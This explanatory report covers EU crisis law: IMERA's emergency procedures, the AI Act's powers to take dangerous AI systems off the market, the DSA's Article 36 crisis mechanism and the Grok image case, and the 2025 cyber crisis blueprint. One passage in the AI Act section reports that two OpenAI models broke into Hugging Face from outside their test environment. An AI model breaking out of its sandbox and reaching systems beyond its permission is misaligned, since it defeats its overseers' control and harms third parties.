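Many products need a safety check, known as a conformity assessment, before a company may sell them in the EU. In an emergency, these checks can delay needed supplies. Article 28 lets the Commission activate special procedures for crisis-relevant goods that are in short supply.

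Suppose a company has designed a new filter mask, but the testing body has a three-month waiting list. The body would have to assess the masks before other products. If undue delays continued, a national authority could allow the company to sell the masks in its country without the usual assessment, provided they met the safety requirements. The Commission could extend this permission to the whole EU. Manufacturers could also rely on equivalent national or international standards, and for some products the Commission could write temporary specifications if no suitable European standard existed.

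Recital 56 lists the 16 laws to which lawmakers added such procedures. They include the EU's general product safety law and laws on machinery, lifts, radio equipment, electrical equipment, pressure vessels, gas appliances, cableways, construction products and protective equipment. The AI Act is not on the list, so IMERA offers no faster route through that Act's checks, even for an AI system that could help in a disaster.

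More importantly, these procedures are meant to bring goods onto the market, and IMERA gives neither the Commission nor the Council the power to order a product's removal, even a dangerous one.

### Priority-rated requests

The final law reduced the proposed order to a priority-rated request. Under Article 29, the Commission may ask a company established in the EU to make or supply certain crisis-relevant goods, but not services, ahead of its other commitments. It may do this only in exceptional situations, when there is a severe and persistent shortage that the law's other measures cannot solve. It must consult the member state where the company is based and show with solid data that the goods are indispensable.

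The request must state clearly that the company is free to refuse. The company can refuse without giving a reason or sending an explicit rejection.

If the company expressly accepts, the Commission adopts an implementing act that sets the quantity, deadline and beneficiaries. The company then has a binding obligation that takes precedence over its earlier commitments for the same goods. The price must be fair and take into account what the company loses by postponing other business.

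A company might accept a request mainly because of the legal protection. Suppose a manufacturer makes 500,000 masks a week for construction companies, and the Commission asks for 2 million within four weeks. To accept, the manufacturer would have to break all its contracts for that month, but its customers could not then claim damages for delays that the request made necessary. The protection covers only contracts under the law of a member state, so a customer with a contract under Swiss law might still sue. The protection also does not apply if the company accepted solely to get out of a contract it no longer wanted.

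The Commission can fine a company that accepts and then fails to comply, whether intentionally or through gross negligence. The maximum fine is €100,000, or €25,000 for a small or medium-sized company. The Commission must first give the company at least 21 days to comment on its preliminary findings, and the Court of Justice can cancel the fine or change its amount. The mask manufacturer could earn an extra €1 million by breaking its promise if an overseas buyer offered 50 cents more per mask. But it would also lose its protection against customers' claims, which may well worry it more than the fine.

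### Buying and sharing supplies

Two or more member states can ask the Commission to buy goods or services on their behalf. They can do this in vigilance mode as well as in an emergency, so they can build up supplies before a shortage becomes severe. The Commission assesses the request with the Board and, if it agrees, invites the other member states to join. It then signs an agreement with the participating states and negotiates with suppliers. It may also buy and store goods itself and resell or donate them.

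The Commission and national authorities can also run a joint purchase. This version is open to candidate countries, European Free Trade Association members such as Norway and Switzerland, and microstates such as Monaco. The agreement can forbid governments to buy the same goods separately during an emergency, so that they don't bid against their own joint purchase. In extreme urgency, the Commission can agree with the supplier to increase a contract by up to 100% of its original value.

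For supplies that already exist, the Commission mostly has to rely on persuasion. When a government reports a shortage, the Commission may recommend that other states share their stocks, speed up permits or help factories switch production. Governments do not have to follow these recommendations.

### What IMERA does not cover

Article 2 excludes several groups of products and services, some of which have their own crisis laws:

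- semiconductors, which fall under the Chips Act
- energy products and electricity
- financial services, including banking, insurance and payments
- defence-related products
- medicines, medical devices and other medical supplies that appear on a special EU health list

Most of IMERA's measures do not apply to the excluded medical goods, but the ban on harmful national restrictions does. A government therefore could not use the exclusion to stop medicines from leaving the country during an emergency.

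IMERA also leaves national security to the member states and does not replace the EU's disaster relief system or the Council's political crisis arrangements. Digital services, including AI, are not among the exclusions.

A single crisis can involve several of these areas. After a severe cyber attack, for instance, companies might need replacement computers, the chips inside them and electricity to run them. IMERA could help with the computers, but the Council would have to apply a separate legal test to activate the Chips Act for the chips, and officials would need energy law for the electricity.

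### How legal scholars judge the result

Somssich writes that the adopted law "seems to be fit for purpose", at least in the sense that it tries to deal with all the problems the single market had during the pandemic. But Somssich asks whether it is flexible enough for different crises, and whether common rules might prevent the institutions from finding the best response. According to Moberg, Somssich's underlying concern is that the drafters focused too much on COVID-19, which may make the law less useful as a general tool.

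IMERA's measures support this concern. They directly address the problems of 2020, such as export bans, stranded workers and mask shortages. They would help much less in a crisis where supplies were plentiful and the problem was stopping something from spreading.

Despite the many cuts, Somssich also considers the Commission's remaining executive powers very important once a mode is active. The Commission still prepares the evidence and the proposals for the Council, and it decides which measures to use. A mode can be activated only if the Commission proposes it.

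Moberg is more concerned about the relationship between the EU and its members. The treaties allow governments to restrict trade for reasons such as public health or security, within limits that the Court of Justice sets. IMERA narrows these exceptions during an emergency. EU law may then forbid a government dealing with a disaster at home from taking a measure that would be legal at other times. EU law would prevail even if the national constitution provided for a state of emergency. Moberg expects some governments will find this hard to accept and may go to court.

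Moberg thinks unclear drafting makes such disputes more likely. IMERA defines a "crisis" and the "internal market emergency mode" but not an "internal market emergency". Bellenghi finds a definition in the description of emergency mode. Moberg disagrees, and points out that officials have to piece the meaning together from several articles. For example, they must distinguish a "severe" negative impact from a "significant" one, words many people would use interchangeably.

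The wording of Article 21 is also circular. It prohibits national restrictions only when a government is responding to an internal market emergency, but the kind of emergency lawmakers had in mind results largely from such restrictions. In the forest fire example, a government could claim that it banned mask exports because of the fires, and that the market emergency came later. Moberg has no doubt that lawmakers meant to cover such bans, since the article would otherwise be pointless, and thinks this argument is fairly unlikely to arise. Still, a reluctant government could use the wording to dispute the prohibition while its ban remains in place.

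It is hard to think of emergencies in which national measures played no part. Moberg considers the 2010 eruption of the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull, when ash endangered air traffic, but even then the air traffic restrictions would probably have been the reason for activating emergency mode. A better example might be the container ship *Ever Given*'s six-day blockage of the Suez Canal in 2021, which disrupted supplies from outside the EU.

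Moberg does not see IMERA as a serious threat to democracy. At least 15 governments must vote to limit their own powers, the available measures are few, and the Court of Justice can review the Council's decision. The vague definition might even help in an unforeseen crisis by leaving the Council some room for judgement, but it could also make ministers hesitate if they expected a legal challenge.

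The main argument for keeping requests voluntary is that the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects the freedom to run a business and to choose one's contracts. Many companies also want to help in a disaster, and the protection against claims may be enough for them to agree. The weakness is that if the only manufacturer of an essential part does not want to help, the Commission can offer it a fair price but has to accept its refusal.

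The emergency law is rather odd when compared with the Chips Act. Lawmakers allowed compulsory orders for chips, which are slow to make, but ruled them out for simpler goods such as masks. A mask factory could respond much sooner, and SNV's practical objections would have carried less weight there.

### Preparations by late 2026

IMERA began to apply on 29 May 2026, about 18 months after it entered into force, a delay meant to give the Commission and governments time to prepare. The European Commission (2026) published factsheets on the law that day, including one for companies. The Board was due to hold its first formal meeting on 4 June, according to Paulic, in *Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act has entered into force*. The agenda included how the situation in the Middle East was affecting supply chains, but IMERA excludes energy products, so it could not deal directly with a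 shortage of oil or gas.

Each government had to choose its representative on the Board, its central liaison office and its contact point for citizens and companies. The Luxembourg government's *Exposé des motifs* for a four-article draft decree explains that the Ministry of the Economy would take on all three roles because the work spans many sectors.

In July 2026, the Commission opened infringement proceedings against 24 of the 27 member states, including Italy, over the rules for internal market emergencies, according to Eunews' *Procedura UE a Italia su norme emergenze mercato unico* (2026). Such proceedings begin with an allegation and do not prove a breach, but given how many were opened, it seems that many countries were not ready on time.

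Delays in national legislation could particularly affect product approval. Of the 16 product laws with emergency procedures, ten, including those on lifts and radio equipment, are directives, which take full effect only after each government has written them into national law. The other six, including the one covering filter masks, are regulations and apply directly.

The Commission and governments also had until 29 May 2026 to set up digital tools, unless suitable ones already existed. These include a secure system for exchanging information and a website where people and companies can find and submit official forms. The law requires officials to develop these tools outside an emergency. It is unclear how many were working by the end of the year.

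Other preparations have later deadlines or none at all. The Commission may, but need not, adopt a contingency framework with detailed arrangements for cooperation, secure communication and public information in a crisis. It must run EU-wide stress tests at least every two years. If that period began when the law started to apply, the first test is due by the end of May 2028. The Commission must also train liaison office staff, organise simulations for them, and encourage companies to draw up voluntary crisis protocols, in which they agree in advance who will do what. The first general evaluation of the law is due in November 2029.

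By early December 2026, there were no reports that the Council had activated vigilance mode or emergency mode. An activation would probably be noticed, because the Council would have to adopt a formal legal act and Parliament would have a right to hear about it as soon as possible.

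## The AI Act of 2024 and national powers to take AI systems off the market

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which Parliament and the Council adopted in June 2024, lets national authorities order an AI system off the market once they find that it is dangerous or breaks the rules. The Act has nothing like IMERA's vigilance or emergency modes, so authorities don't have to wait for ministers to declare a crisis.

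The AI Act borrows its approach from product safety law and treats AI systems much as older EU laws treat toys and lifts. The company that develops a system, called the provider, must make sure it meets the rules before selling it. National market surveillance authorities check products on the market and can step in if something is wrong.

The Act bans a few AI practices and sets detailed requirements for high-risk systems. These include many systems used in education, employment and critical infrastructure, as well as AI that keeps certain regulated products safe. Providers must make clear to users that a chatbot is a machine, and must mark the output of image generators as artificial. Most other systems face few obligations.

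These powers apply to AI systems, the products people use. The Commission has separate powers over general-purpose models. Under *Article 93* of the Act, for example, it can request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

### From a suspicion to an order

The following example is invented. In 2028, ambulance services in five member states start using a new AI system that ranks emergency calls by urgency. It ranks some heart attacks as minor, and doctors in Finland complain to the Finnish market surveillance authority.

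The authority would follow Article 79, the Act's main article on dangerous systems (European Commission, *Article 79*). If it has sufficient reason to think that a system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, as it surely would if ambulances were delayed, it must evaluate whether the system complies with the Act. It can examine the provider's documentation, data sets and source code (European Commission, *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*). Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, the EU's general law on market surveillance, also lets it make unannounced inspections, obtain samples under a cover identity and reverse-engineer them (EUR-Lex, 2024).

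The Act sets no deadline for the evaluation, and it could take a long time if the evidence is abroad. An authority that cannot obtain information itself may ask its counterpart in another member state, which normally has up to 30 days to supply it. Governments may also require their authorities to get a court's approval before using some of their powers.

If the authority finds a breach, it must order the provider without undue delay to correct, withdraw or recall the system. A withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall also covers products that customers already have. For ambulance software, a recall would probably mean disabling it. The authority sets a deadline of at most 15 working days, or less if another product law has a shorter limit. It could give the provider a single day if lives were at risk.

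The provider has a right to be heard before the order and normally gets at least ten working days to respond. The authority can skip this step if the matter is too urgent, for example because of a danger to health, but it must then hear the provider as soon as possible and promptly review the order.

If the provider does not correct the problem in time, the authority must ban or restrict the system on its national market, or have it withdrawn or recalled. The provider may also have to pay a fine. For a large company, the maximum for most breaches is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and for prohibited practices it is €35 million or 7%.

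### Objections from other countries

A provider that obeys the Finnish order must correct the system everywhere in the EU. If the provider refuses, the Finnish authority can stop the system only in Finland, and ambulance services in the other four countries may go on using it.

Finland must therefore notify the Commission and the other member states of its measures and send them its evidence and the provider's arguments. They have three months to object, or 30 days if the case concerns a prohibited practice. The Finnish measure stays in force in the meantime. If nobody objects, the measure counts as justified, and the other national authorities must act against the system too. They may act sooner if they reach the same conclusion themselves.

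If another authority objects, or the Commission thinks the measure is contrary to EU law, the Commission consults Finland and the provider. Within six months of Finland's notification, or 60 days for a prohibited practice, it must decide whether the measure is justified, according to *Article 81* in the annotated edition of the Act published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit. If the Commission considers the measure justified, all member states must restrict the system. Otherwise Finland must lift its measure.

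The long periods thus delay action in the rest of the EU more than in the country that discovers the problem. That may be acceptable for a physical product, since a faulty lift in Helsinki does not endanger anyone in Lisbon. But a provider can sell software in all 27 countries on the same day, and a fault may appear in all of them at once.

### Dangerous systems that break no rule

The evaluation under Article 79 tests whether a system complies with the Act. But the ambulance software might have met every requirement and still failed for a reason nobody foresaw. The European Commission's *Article 82* covers systems that comply but still pose a risk. After consulting the national body that protects fundamental rights, the authority must require the provider to remove the risk and may set a deadline. It can act on a danger to "other aspects of public interest protection" as well as to health,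 safety or fundamental rights.

Article 82 sets no fixed deadlines. The government must immediately inform the Commission, which reviews the measure even if no other country objects and may propose a different one. The article allows "all appropriate measures", which would presumably include withdrawal or recall if nothing milder removed the danger, though it mentions neither.

The power covers only high-risk systems, and providers might try to avoid that label. Article 80 lets an authority examine a system that its provider has classified as not high-risk, as Springlex's *Article 80 Procedure for dealing with AI systems classified by the provider* sets out. If the authority disagrees, it can require the provider to meet the high-risk rules. Article 83 deals with formal faults, such as a missing conformity mark, and would rarely matter in an emergency.

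An authority would probably have to rely on Regulation 2019/1020 to act against a system that is not high-risk and breaks none of the Act's rules but turns out to be dangerous anyway. The regulation requires authorities to have a product withdrawn or recalled if it presents a serious risk that no other effective means can eliminate, or else to prohibit its sale. They must base the decision on an assessment of the hazard and how likely it is to occur, but they need not find that the provider broke a rule.

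How far this helps depends on the danger. An AI fitness coach that recommended poisonous doses of a supplement would threaten its users' health, and the authority would have a good case against it. Its case would be weaker against a programming assistant that broke into other companies' computers, because the regulation was designed for products that injure people. The provider could argue that stolen data is a matter for the police or for cybersecurity law.

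Regulation 2019/1020 also contains a measure that suits online AI services. If no other measure would effectively eliminate a serious risk, an authority can require a website's operator to remove content about the product or warn users. If the operator does not comply, the authority can require internet companies to restrict access to the site. This could work even against a provider with no staff in the EU, although users might get around the block. Italy has already blocked chatbots, but under data protection law.

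### Reports of serious incidents

An authority can evaluate a system only if it knows that something is wrong. Providers of high-risk systems must therefore report serious incidents as soon as they have established that the system caused the incident or probably did. The European Commission's *Article 73* gives the latest dates, which depend on what happened:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or for a widespread infringement
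- ten days for a death
- 15 days for other serious incidents

A widespread infringement can be the same unlawful practice by one operator in at least three member states, according to Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents*. The other serious incidents are serious harm to someone's health, property or the environment, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The reporting period starts when the provider or, where applicable, the organisation using the system becomes aware of the incident.

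The provider may send an incomplete report first and fill in the details later. It must investigate and take corrective action, but it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. In the ambulance example, the engineers would have to notify the Finnish authority before they overwrote the faulty version.

The authority has seven days from receiving the report to take appropriate measures under the serious-risk rules. This is one of the few fixed deadlines for the authority rather than the company. The authority must also notify the Commission of the incident immediately, whether or not it has taken action.

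The two-day rule may matter less for critical infrastructure. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* describes a Commission proposal under which companies in sectors that already have equivalent reporting duties under other laws, such as the EU's cybersecurity directive, would use Article 73 only to report breaches of fundamental rights. If an AI system shut down part of a power grid, the first report might go to a cybersecurity authority with no power to recall AI systems.

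### The emergency exception for unchecked systems

The Act has one exception written specifically for emergencies, which allows AI systems to be put into use quickly. High-risk systems normally have to pass a conformity assessment before anyone may sell or use them. Under Article 46, reproduced in RGPD's *Derogation from conformity assessment procedure*, a national authority may authorise a particular system before the assessment is complete, but only for exceptional reasons such as protecting public security, people's lives and health, the environment or key industrial sites.

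Suppose a flood has cut off several towns, and a company has developed an AI system that finds survivors in drone pictures. The authority could allow rescue services to use it for a limited time while the assessment continued, but only if it concluded that the system met the Act's technical requirements. The authorisation would apply only in that country, and the other member states and the Commission would have 15 calendar days to object. If any of them objected, the Commission would decide whether the authorisation was justified, with no fixed deadline.

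In urgent cases, police and civil protection services may start using a system without authorisation, as long as they request it during or soon after use. If the authority refuses, they must stop at once and discard all the results. This would be odd for rescuers, who may already have used the results to find people.

For AI in certain regulated products, only the exceptions in the relevant product laws apply. IMERA's faster approval procedures could therefore help with some radio equipment that contains AI, for example.

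### What the Act does not cover

In line with the treaties, the Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even if a private company runs them. It does cover public security, which includes much ordinary police work. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* argues that national security and public security are hard to tell apart in practice, and expects legal uncertainty as a result. In an emergency, a government that did not want a system inspected could claim that the system served national security, and settling that claim would take time.

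The Act also excludes research, development and prototyping before a product's release, as the European Commission's *Scope and objectives* explains. A national authority therefore could not use Article 79 against a system that a company was still developing, however dangerous the experiments. It is less clear whether the Act covers a company's internal use of its own system. It applies to systems that a provider puts into service for its own use in the EU, so it would probably cover a company that had its AI run its European offices, but probably not one that did the same in California.

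The EU may hear little about such cases, as an incident in July 2026 showed. OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face from outside their test environment (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company's blog post.

### Later dates for the high-risk rules

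The Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, changed the AI Act when it entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply (full text in Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The requirements for high-risk uses such as employment and education now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. According to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lawmakers delayed the rules because late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities had made it harder for companies to comply.

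The Omnibus did not amend Articles 79 to 83, but the delay leaves authorities with much less to enforce under them. A recital reproduced in Springlex (2024) says the Article 79 procedure is for high-risk systems that present a risk, prohibited systems, and systems that breach the transparency rules and present a risk. As of December 2026, only the prohibitions and the transparency rules apply. If the ambulance software had failed this year, the authority could not have found that it breached the high-risk requirements.

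Article 82 and the duty to report incidents both concern high-risk systems, and lawmakers also postponed the provisions that define which systems are high-risk. An authority therefore probably couldn't apply either of them to any system with confidence before December 2027. Until then, the main power available against a dangerous AI system that breaks no current rule is likely to be the general power over products that present a serious risk.

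Many older systems will be exempt from the high-risk requirements even after these dates. A system already on the market by then must comply only if its design changes significantly, and according to a recital on EUR-Lex, its provider may keep selling new units. Providers of high-risk systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. If the ambulance software had gone on sale in November 2027, the exemption could have covered it for a time.

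Lawmakers also moved machinery to a group of products, including cars and aircraft, for which separate laws regulate high-risk AI. An authority that wanted to stop a dangerous factory robot would have to use its powers under those laws.

The Omnibus added to the list of prohibited practices. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems for making child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban also covers general image generators whose providers have not taken reasonable measures to prevent such use. Authorities can apply the shorter periods for prohibited practices to these cases.

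### Which systems the AI Office supervises

National authorities also no longer lead enforcement for some of the best-known AI products. Only the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, can now enforce the Act against a system's provider if the same company or corporate group also developed the underlying model. This is the case for most of the major chatbots. The AI Office is also responsible for AI systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine.

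As exceptions, national authorities remain responsible for AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the courts, and for systems that the police, border authorities or financial institutions provide. They also supervise most organisations that only use a system, even if the AI Office supervises its provider. The Finnish authority could act against the ambulance software if a start-up had built it on another company's model, but the AI Office would generally handle the case if the model's developer had built the software.

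A national authority that suspects a breach by such a provider can send the AI Office a reasoned request to look into it. The AI Office must say within four months whether it intends to act. That is a long time if people are already being harmed, although the Office could answer the same day.

The AI Office has the powers of a national authority, including the power to order a withdrawal or recall. Before ordering either, it must notify the authorities in the countries concerned. To force a company to comply, it can impose penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover for each day of delay. This is more than three times the daily rate for ignoring a priority-rated order under the Chips Act.

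The AI Office must send a company its preliminary findings before formally deciding that the company has broken the rules. The new articles contain no explicit exception for urgent cases, but the general rule on hearings has one, and a recital says that the AI Office may rely directly on the general power to order corrective action. The AI Office could probably act quickly on that basis, but a company might challenge this in court.

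### National authorities in 2026

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to appoint a market surveillance authority and a separate body to oversee conformity assessment. By 17 June 2026, only nine of the 27 had appointed both, according to the Future of Life Institute: Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania, Malta and Slovenia. Another 12, including Germany, France and Spain, had made partial progress. Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece had appointed neither.

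The number has probably risen since. Germany had a bill before parliament, and Poland's lower house passed one on 11 June. Poland plans a new commission that could inspect companies and order systems off the market, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103*.

Naming an authority does not guarantee that it is ready to work. Denmark's law took effect in August 2025 and names three market surveillance authorities. But B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported a year later that Denmark still had no national supervisor and that Danes had nowhere to complain. A national order is also hard to enforce across the EU if some countries have no authority to act on it. In the ambulance example, Belgium would have to restrict the system once the Finnish measure counted as justified, but it might not have an authority to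 do so.

The AI Office has staffing problems of its own. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the Commission's new powers over models began in August, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports criticism of the Commission over the pace and resources of enforcement.

The Commission took the first enforcement steps under those powers on 1 September, when it sent requests for information to more than 30 AI companies, according to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*. The requests covered safety, security and copyright, and were a much milder measure than an order to withdraw a product. It is unclear whether any national authority has yet used the Act to order an AI system off the market.

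## Crisis rules for online platforms and large cyber incidents, 2022 to 2026

Article 36 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, gives the Commission a standby power for crises. The Commission can require the largest platforms and search engines to reduce their contribution to a serious threat, without a vote in the Council. The EU has no such power over companies during large cyber attacks. It relies on a crisis plan, a network of national authorities and a reserve of experts who help the victims.

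### How Article 36 works

Under the final text of the DSA (Council of the EU, 2022), a crisis exists when "extraordinary circumstances" seriously threaten public security or public health in the EU or a significant part of it. The recitals give armed conflicts (including emerging ones), terrorism, natural disasters and pandemics as examples. Unlike the Chips Act and IMERA, the DSA doesn't require evidence of a shortage or a blocked border, so an event that endangered many people without disturbing trade could qualify.

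The first step is a recommendation from the European Board for Digital Services, which consists of the national regulators that enforce the DSA. Each member state has one vote, and a simple majority is enough. The Commission then chooses whether to adopt a decision. The DSA sets no minimum waiting period for either step.

The Commission can address the decision only to platforms and search engines it has formally designated as "very large", meaning they have at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. The decision can require them to assess whether their service contributes significantly to the threat, take effective and proportionate measures against that contribution, and report on the results. The Commission must show that these actions are strictly necessary. They can last up to three months, and the Commission can extend them by up to three more if the Board recommends it.

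The companies choose the measures. They might change their ranking algorithms, hire more moderators, label deepfakes or display official advice. A company could probably also switch off an AI feature, since the DSA's list of possible measures includes adapting a service's features. But the Commission cannot order it to do so.

Suppose an accident at a nuclear power station threatens several countries, and AI-generated videos direct people towards the radiation. The Board recommends action that evening, and the next morning the Commission gives three platforms 24 hours to respond. One removes the videos and another labels them as fake, but the third only adds a link to the official evacuation map. If people still follow the videos on the third platform, the Commission can consult the Board and require the company to review its choice, but the company still picks the measure.

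DSA Observatory's *The DSA's crisis approach* suggests that, technically, a company could complete such a review and change nothing, though the Commission would probably press it privately. The Commission could also argue that changing nothing breaches Article 36, which requires the measures to be effective. Fines for breaking the DSA can reach 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. For a company with the same turnover as the chip maker in the earlier example (€6 million a day), 6% would be about €131 million, compared with €100,000 under IMERA. But the Commission must first send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 14 days for a reply, so a fine would probably come too late to influence the first days of a crisis.

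### The dispute of 2022

The original DSA proposal did not include this power. Bertuzzi (2022) reports in *DSA* that the Commission presented the idea to the member states on 22 March 2022, less than four weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The Council had just banned the Russian state media outlets RT and Sputnik and required platforms to remove their content. The Commission wanted the power to require extra measures from large platforms in future crises. By then, Parliament and the Council were already in final negotiations on the law.

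In April, 38 civil society organisations objected that the Commission could "unilaterally declare an EU-wide state of emergency". The draft defined a crisis vaguely and set no time limit, so they feared the Commission might restrict access to information for years unless a court stopped it. Access Now's *Civil Society To EU* welcomed discussion of emergency measures but warned that this last-minute addition could severely restrict free expression for millions of people.

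Lawmakers responded by requiring the Board's recommendation and limiting the measures to three months. The first change is probably more important, because the DSA bars the national regulators on the Board from taking instructions from their governments, so neither the Commission nor a group of ministers can start the process alone.

The definition of a crisis remains broad. DSA Observatory points out that a threat alone is enough, and that the law gives examples but no criteria. It asks whether emergency measures might become routine as wars, climate disasters and other crises overlap. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which published *Online Crisis Protocols* (2022), still had concerns about fundamental rights after lawmakers adopted the DSA.

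The Commission appears never to have used the crisis mechanism in Article 36 of the DSA. It would have to publish any decision to do so, so secret use is unlikely. In a January 2025 letter about possible foreign interference in Germany, Henna Virkkunen (2025), the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, wrote that the Commission could trigger the mechanism if the situation met the threshold for a crisis, but only where strictly necessary. An answer to Parliament the same year, by Virkkunen (2025), in *Parliamentary question*, listed formal proceedings, information requests and orders to retain data, all ordinary enforcement measures, among the Commission's actions under the DSA.

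### Voluntary crisis protocols

Article 48 allows the Commission to draw up crisis protocols with platforms in advance, if the Board recommends it. Smaller platforms can also take part. A protocol should define the crisis it covers and specify who activates the protocol, what each participant does and how long the measures last. Typical measures are displaying official information, naming a contact person for emergencies and assigning more staff to handle reports of illegal content.

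Joining a protocol is voluntary, and if one works badly, the Commission can only ask the participants to revise it. But independent auditors check every year whether very large services have kept the promises they made in a protocol. The DSA Observatory notes that breaking a promise could lead to a fine if the company had relied on the protocol to meet its general duty to reduce risks.

In November 2025, the Commission announced that it was preparing a DSA incident and crisis protocol (eucrim, *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act*). It is meant to help authorities coordinate during large or cross-border incidents, such as foreign interference in an election. The protocol was part of the European Democracy Shield package. Jahangir (2025, *EU's Democracy Shield Prioritizes Coordination With Tech Firms Over Enforcement*) criticised the package for relying more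 on voluntary measures than on enforcement. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (2026) has since called for crisis protocols to be strengthened and used more, particularly against online risks arising from wars.

### Which AI services are covered

On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. It was the first generative AI service to be designated and one of 28 designated services at that point, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) reports that OpenAI had declared 159.1 million average monthly users in the EU, more than three times the threshold for designation.

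The designation took a long time. OpenAI had declared about 120 million users in October 2025, but ChatGPT did not fit easily into the law's categories because it is not strictly a search service, according to Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*. The obligations for very large services, including Article 36, begin four months after the Commission notifies the company, which for ChatGPT means the end of December 2026 or the beginning of January 2027. If a crisis had broken out in early December 2026, the Commission could not yet have addressed a crisis decision to OpenAI, more than a year after ChatGPT had clearly passed the threshold.

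These rules can also cover AI that is part of another designated service, a view the Commission took in October 2025. That is why they cover the chatbot Grok when people use it on the social network X, and presumably also the AI answers in Google's search engine.

ChatGPT appears to be the only stand-alone chatbot designated so far, so the Commission could not address a crisis decision to its competitors. A decision about ChatGPT would also probably not cover other companies' products that run on OpenAI's models. Many details remain unsettled, and Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, expect some to become clear only after the Commission has supervised the service for a while.

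### The Grok images

In early 2026, people used Grok to make sexualised images of women and children on a huge scale. The Commission dealt with the matter through the DSA's ordinary procedures, and it was already investigating X for other reasons:

- **18 December 2023:** The Commission opened an investigation into X's handling of illegal content, its recommendations and other matters.
- **19 September 2025:** It asked X for information about Grok, according to datalawgy, in *DSA tracker #7*.
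- **5 December 2025:** It fined X €120 million for deceptive design, poor advertising transparency and insufficient access to data for researchers.
- **Mid-January 2026:** Indonesia and Malaysia became the first countries to block Grok temporarily, as bluewin's *EU investigates Musk's X over sexualized AI images* reports.
- **22 January 2026:** The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok had produced three million such images within days (LexisNexis (2026)).
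- **26 January 2026:** The Commission opened a formal investigation into Grok on X, as it announced in European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026).

The European Commission is investigating whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks before it added Grok's functions to its service in the EU. These duties come from Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA, according to *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance* (Bellissens, 2026). Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission investigation into X's compliance with obligations under Digital Services Act* (2026) lists the investigation as under deliberation. X did introduce new safeguards against "undressing" real people, but in response to the international outcry, according to the Resilient Media for Democracy Observatory (2026), which suggests that public pressure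 worked faster than the law.

Article 36 would have been a poor fit. The images seriously harmed their victims, but it is doubtful that they threatened public security or public health across a significant part of the EU. Even if they had, Article 36 would have left the choice of remedy to X.

A better option was Article 70, which lets the Commission order interim measures during an investigation if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to users. The Commission needs only preliminary evidence of an infringement, and the DSA's rule on prior hearings does not mention these orders. Unlike Article 36, Article 70 lets the Commission decide what the company must do. The Commission could probably have ordered X to suspend Grok's image functions in the EU for a limited time. X might have argued that many people in the images were not its users, although many surely were. If X had ignored the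 order, it would have risked a fine of up to 6% of its annual turnover and penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay.

The Commission did not initially impose a fine or a block. One of its spokespeople had described switching off Grok in the EU as a last resort. The DSA also treats blocking a whole service as a last resort. The Commission must first have used all its other powers, and the infringement must still be causing serious harm. The Commission then gives interested parties at least 14 working days to comment before asking the regulator in the company's home country, which is Ireland for X, to step in. The regulator can demand an action plan from the company's management. If that fails, and the infringement involves a crime that threatens people's lives or safety, the regulator can ask a national court to block access for four weeks, which can be extended.

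This route could easily take months or years, as the Commission took almost two years to reach the fine of December 2025. For images like Grok's, authorities have had another option since 2 December 2026, when the AI Act's ban on systems that can generate them took effect.

### The 2025 plan for cyber crises

The DSA covers what people see and share online, so it would be of little use if hackers shut down a power grid. On 6 June 2025, EU telecoms ministers adopted a plan for such cases, the Council of the EU's *EU blueprint for cyber crisis management* (2025). It replaced a 2017 plan and took account of newer cybersecurity laws (CADE, *Council of the EU adopts updated cyber crisis management blueprint*).

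The blueprint describes which EU bodies and networks do what in each phase of a crisis (Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium, *The Council of the European Union has adopted a new Cybersecurity Blueprint*). It also covers public communication, recovery and cooperation with NATO (EUbusiness, *EU blueprint for European cyber crises*). In *New Cyber Blueprint to Scale Up the EU Cybersecurity Crisis Management*, ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, praised member states for adopting it in "record speed", 102 days after the Commission's proposal. Adoption was probably faster because the blueprint is a recommendation, which governments do not have to follow.

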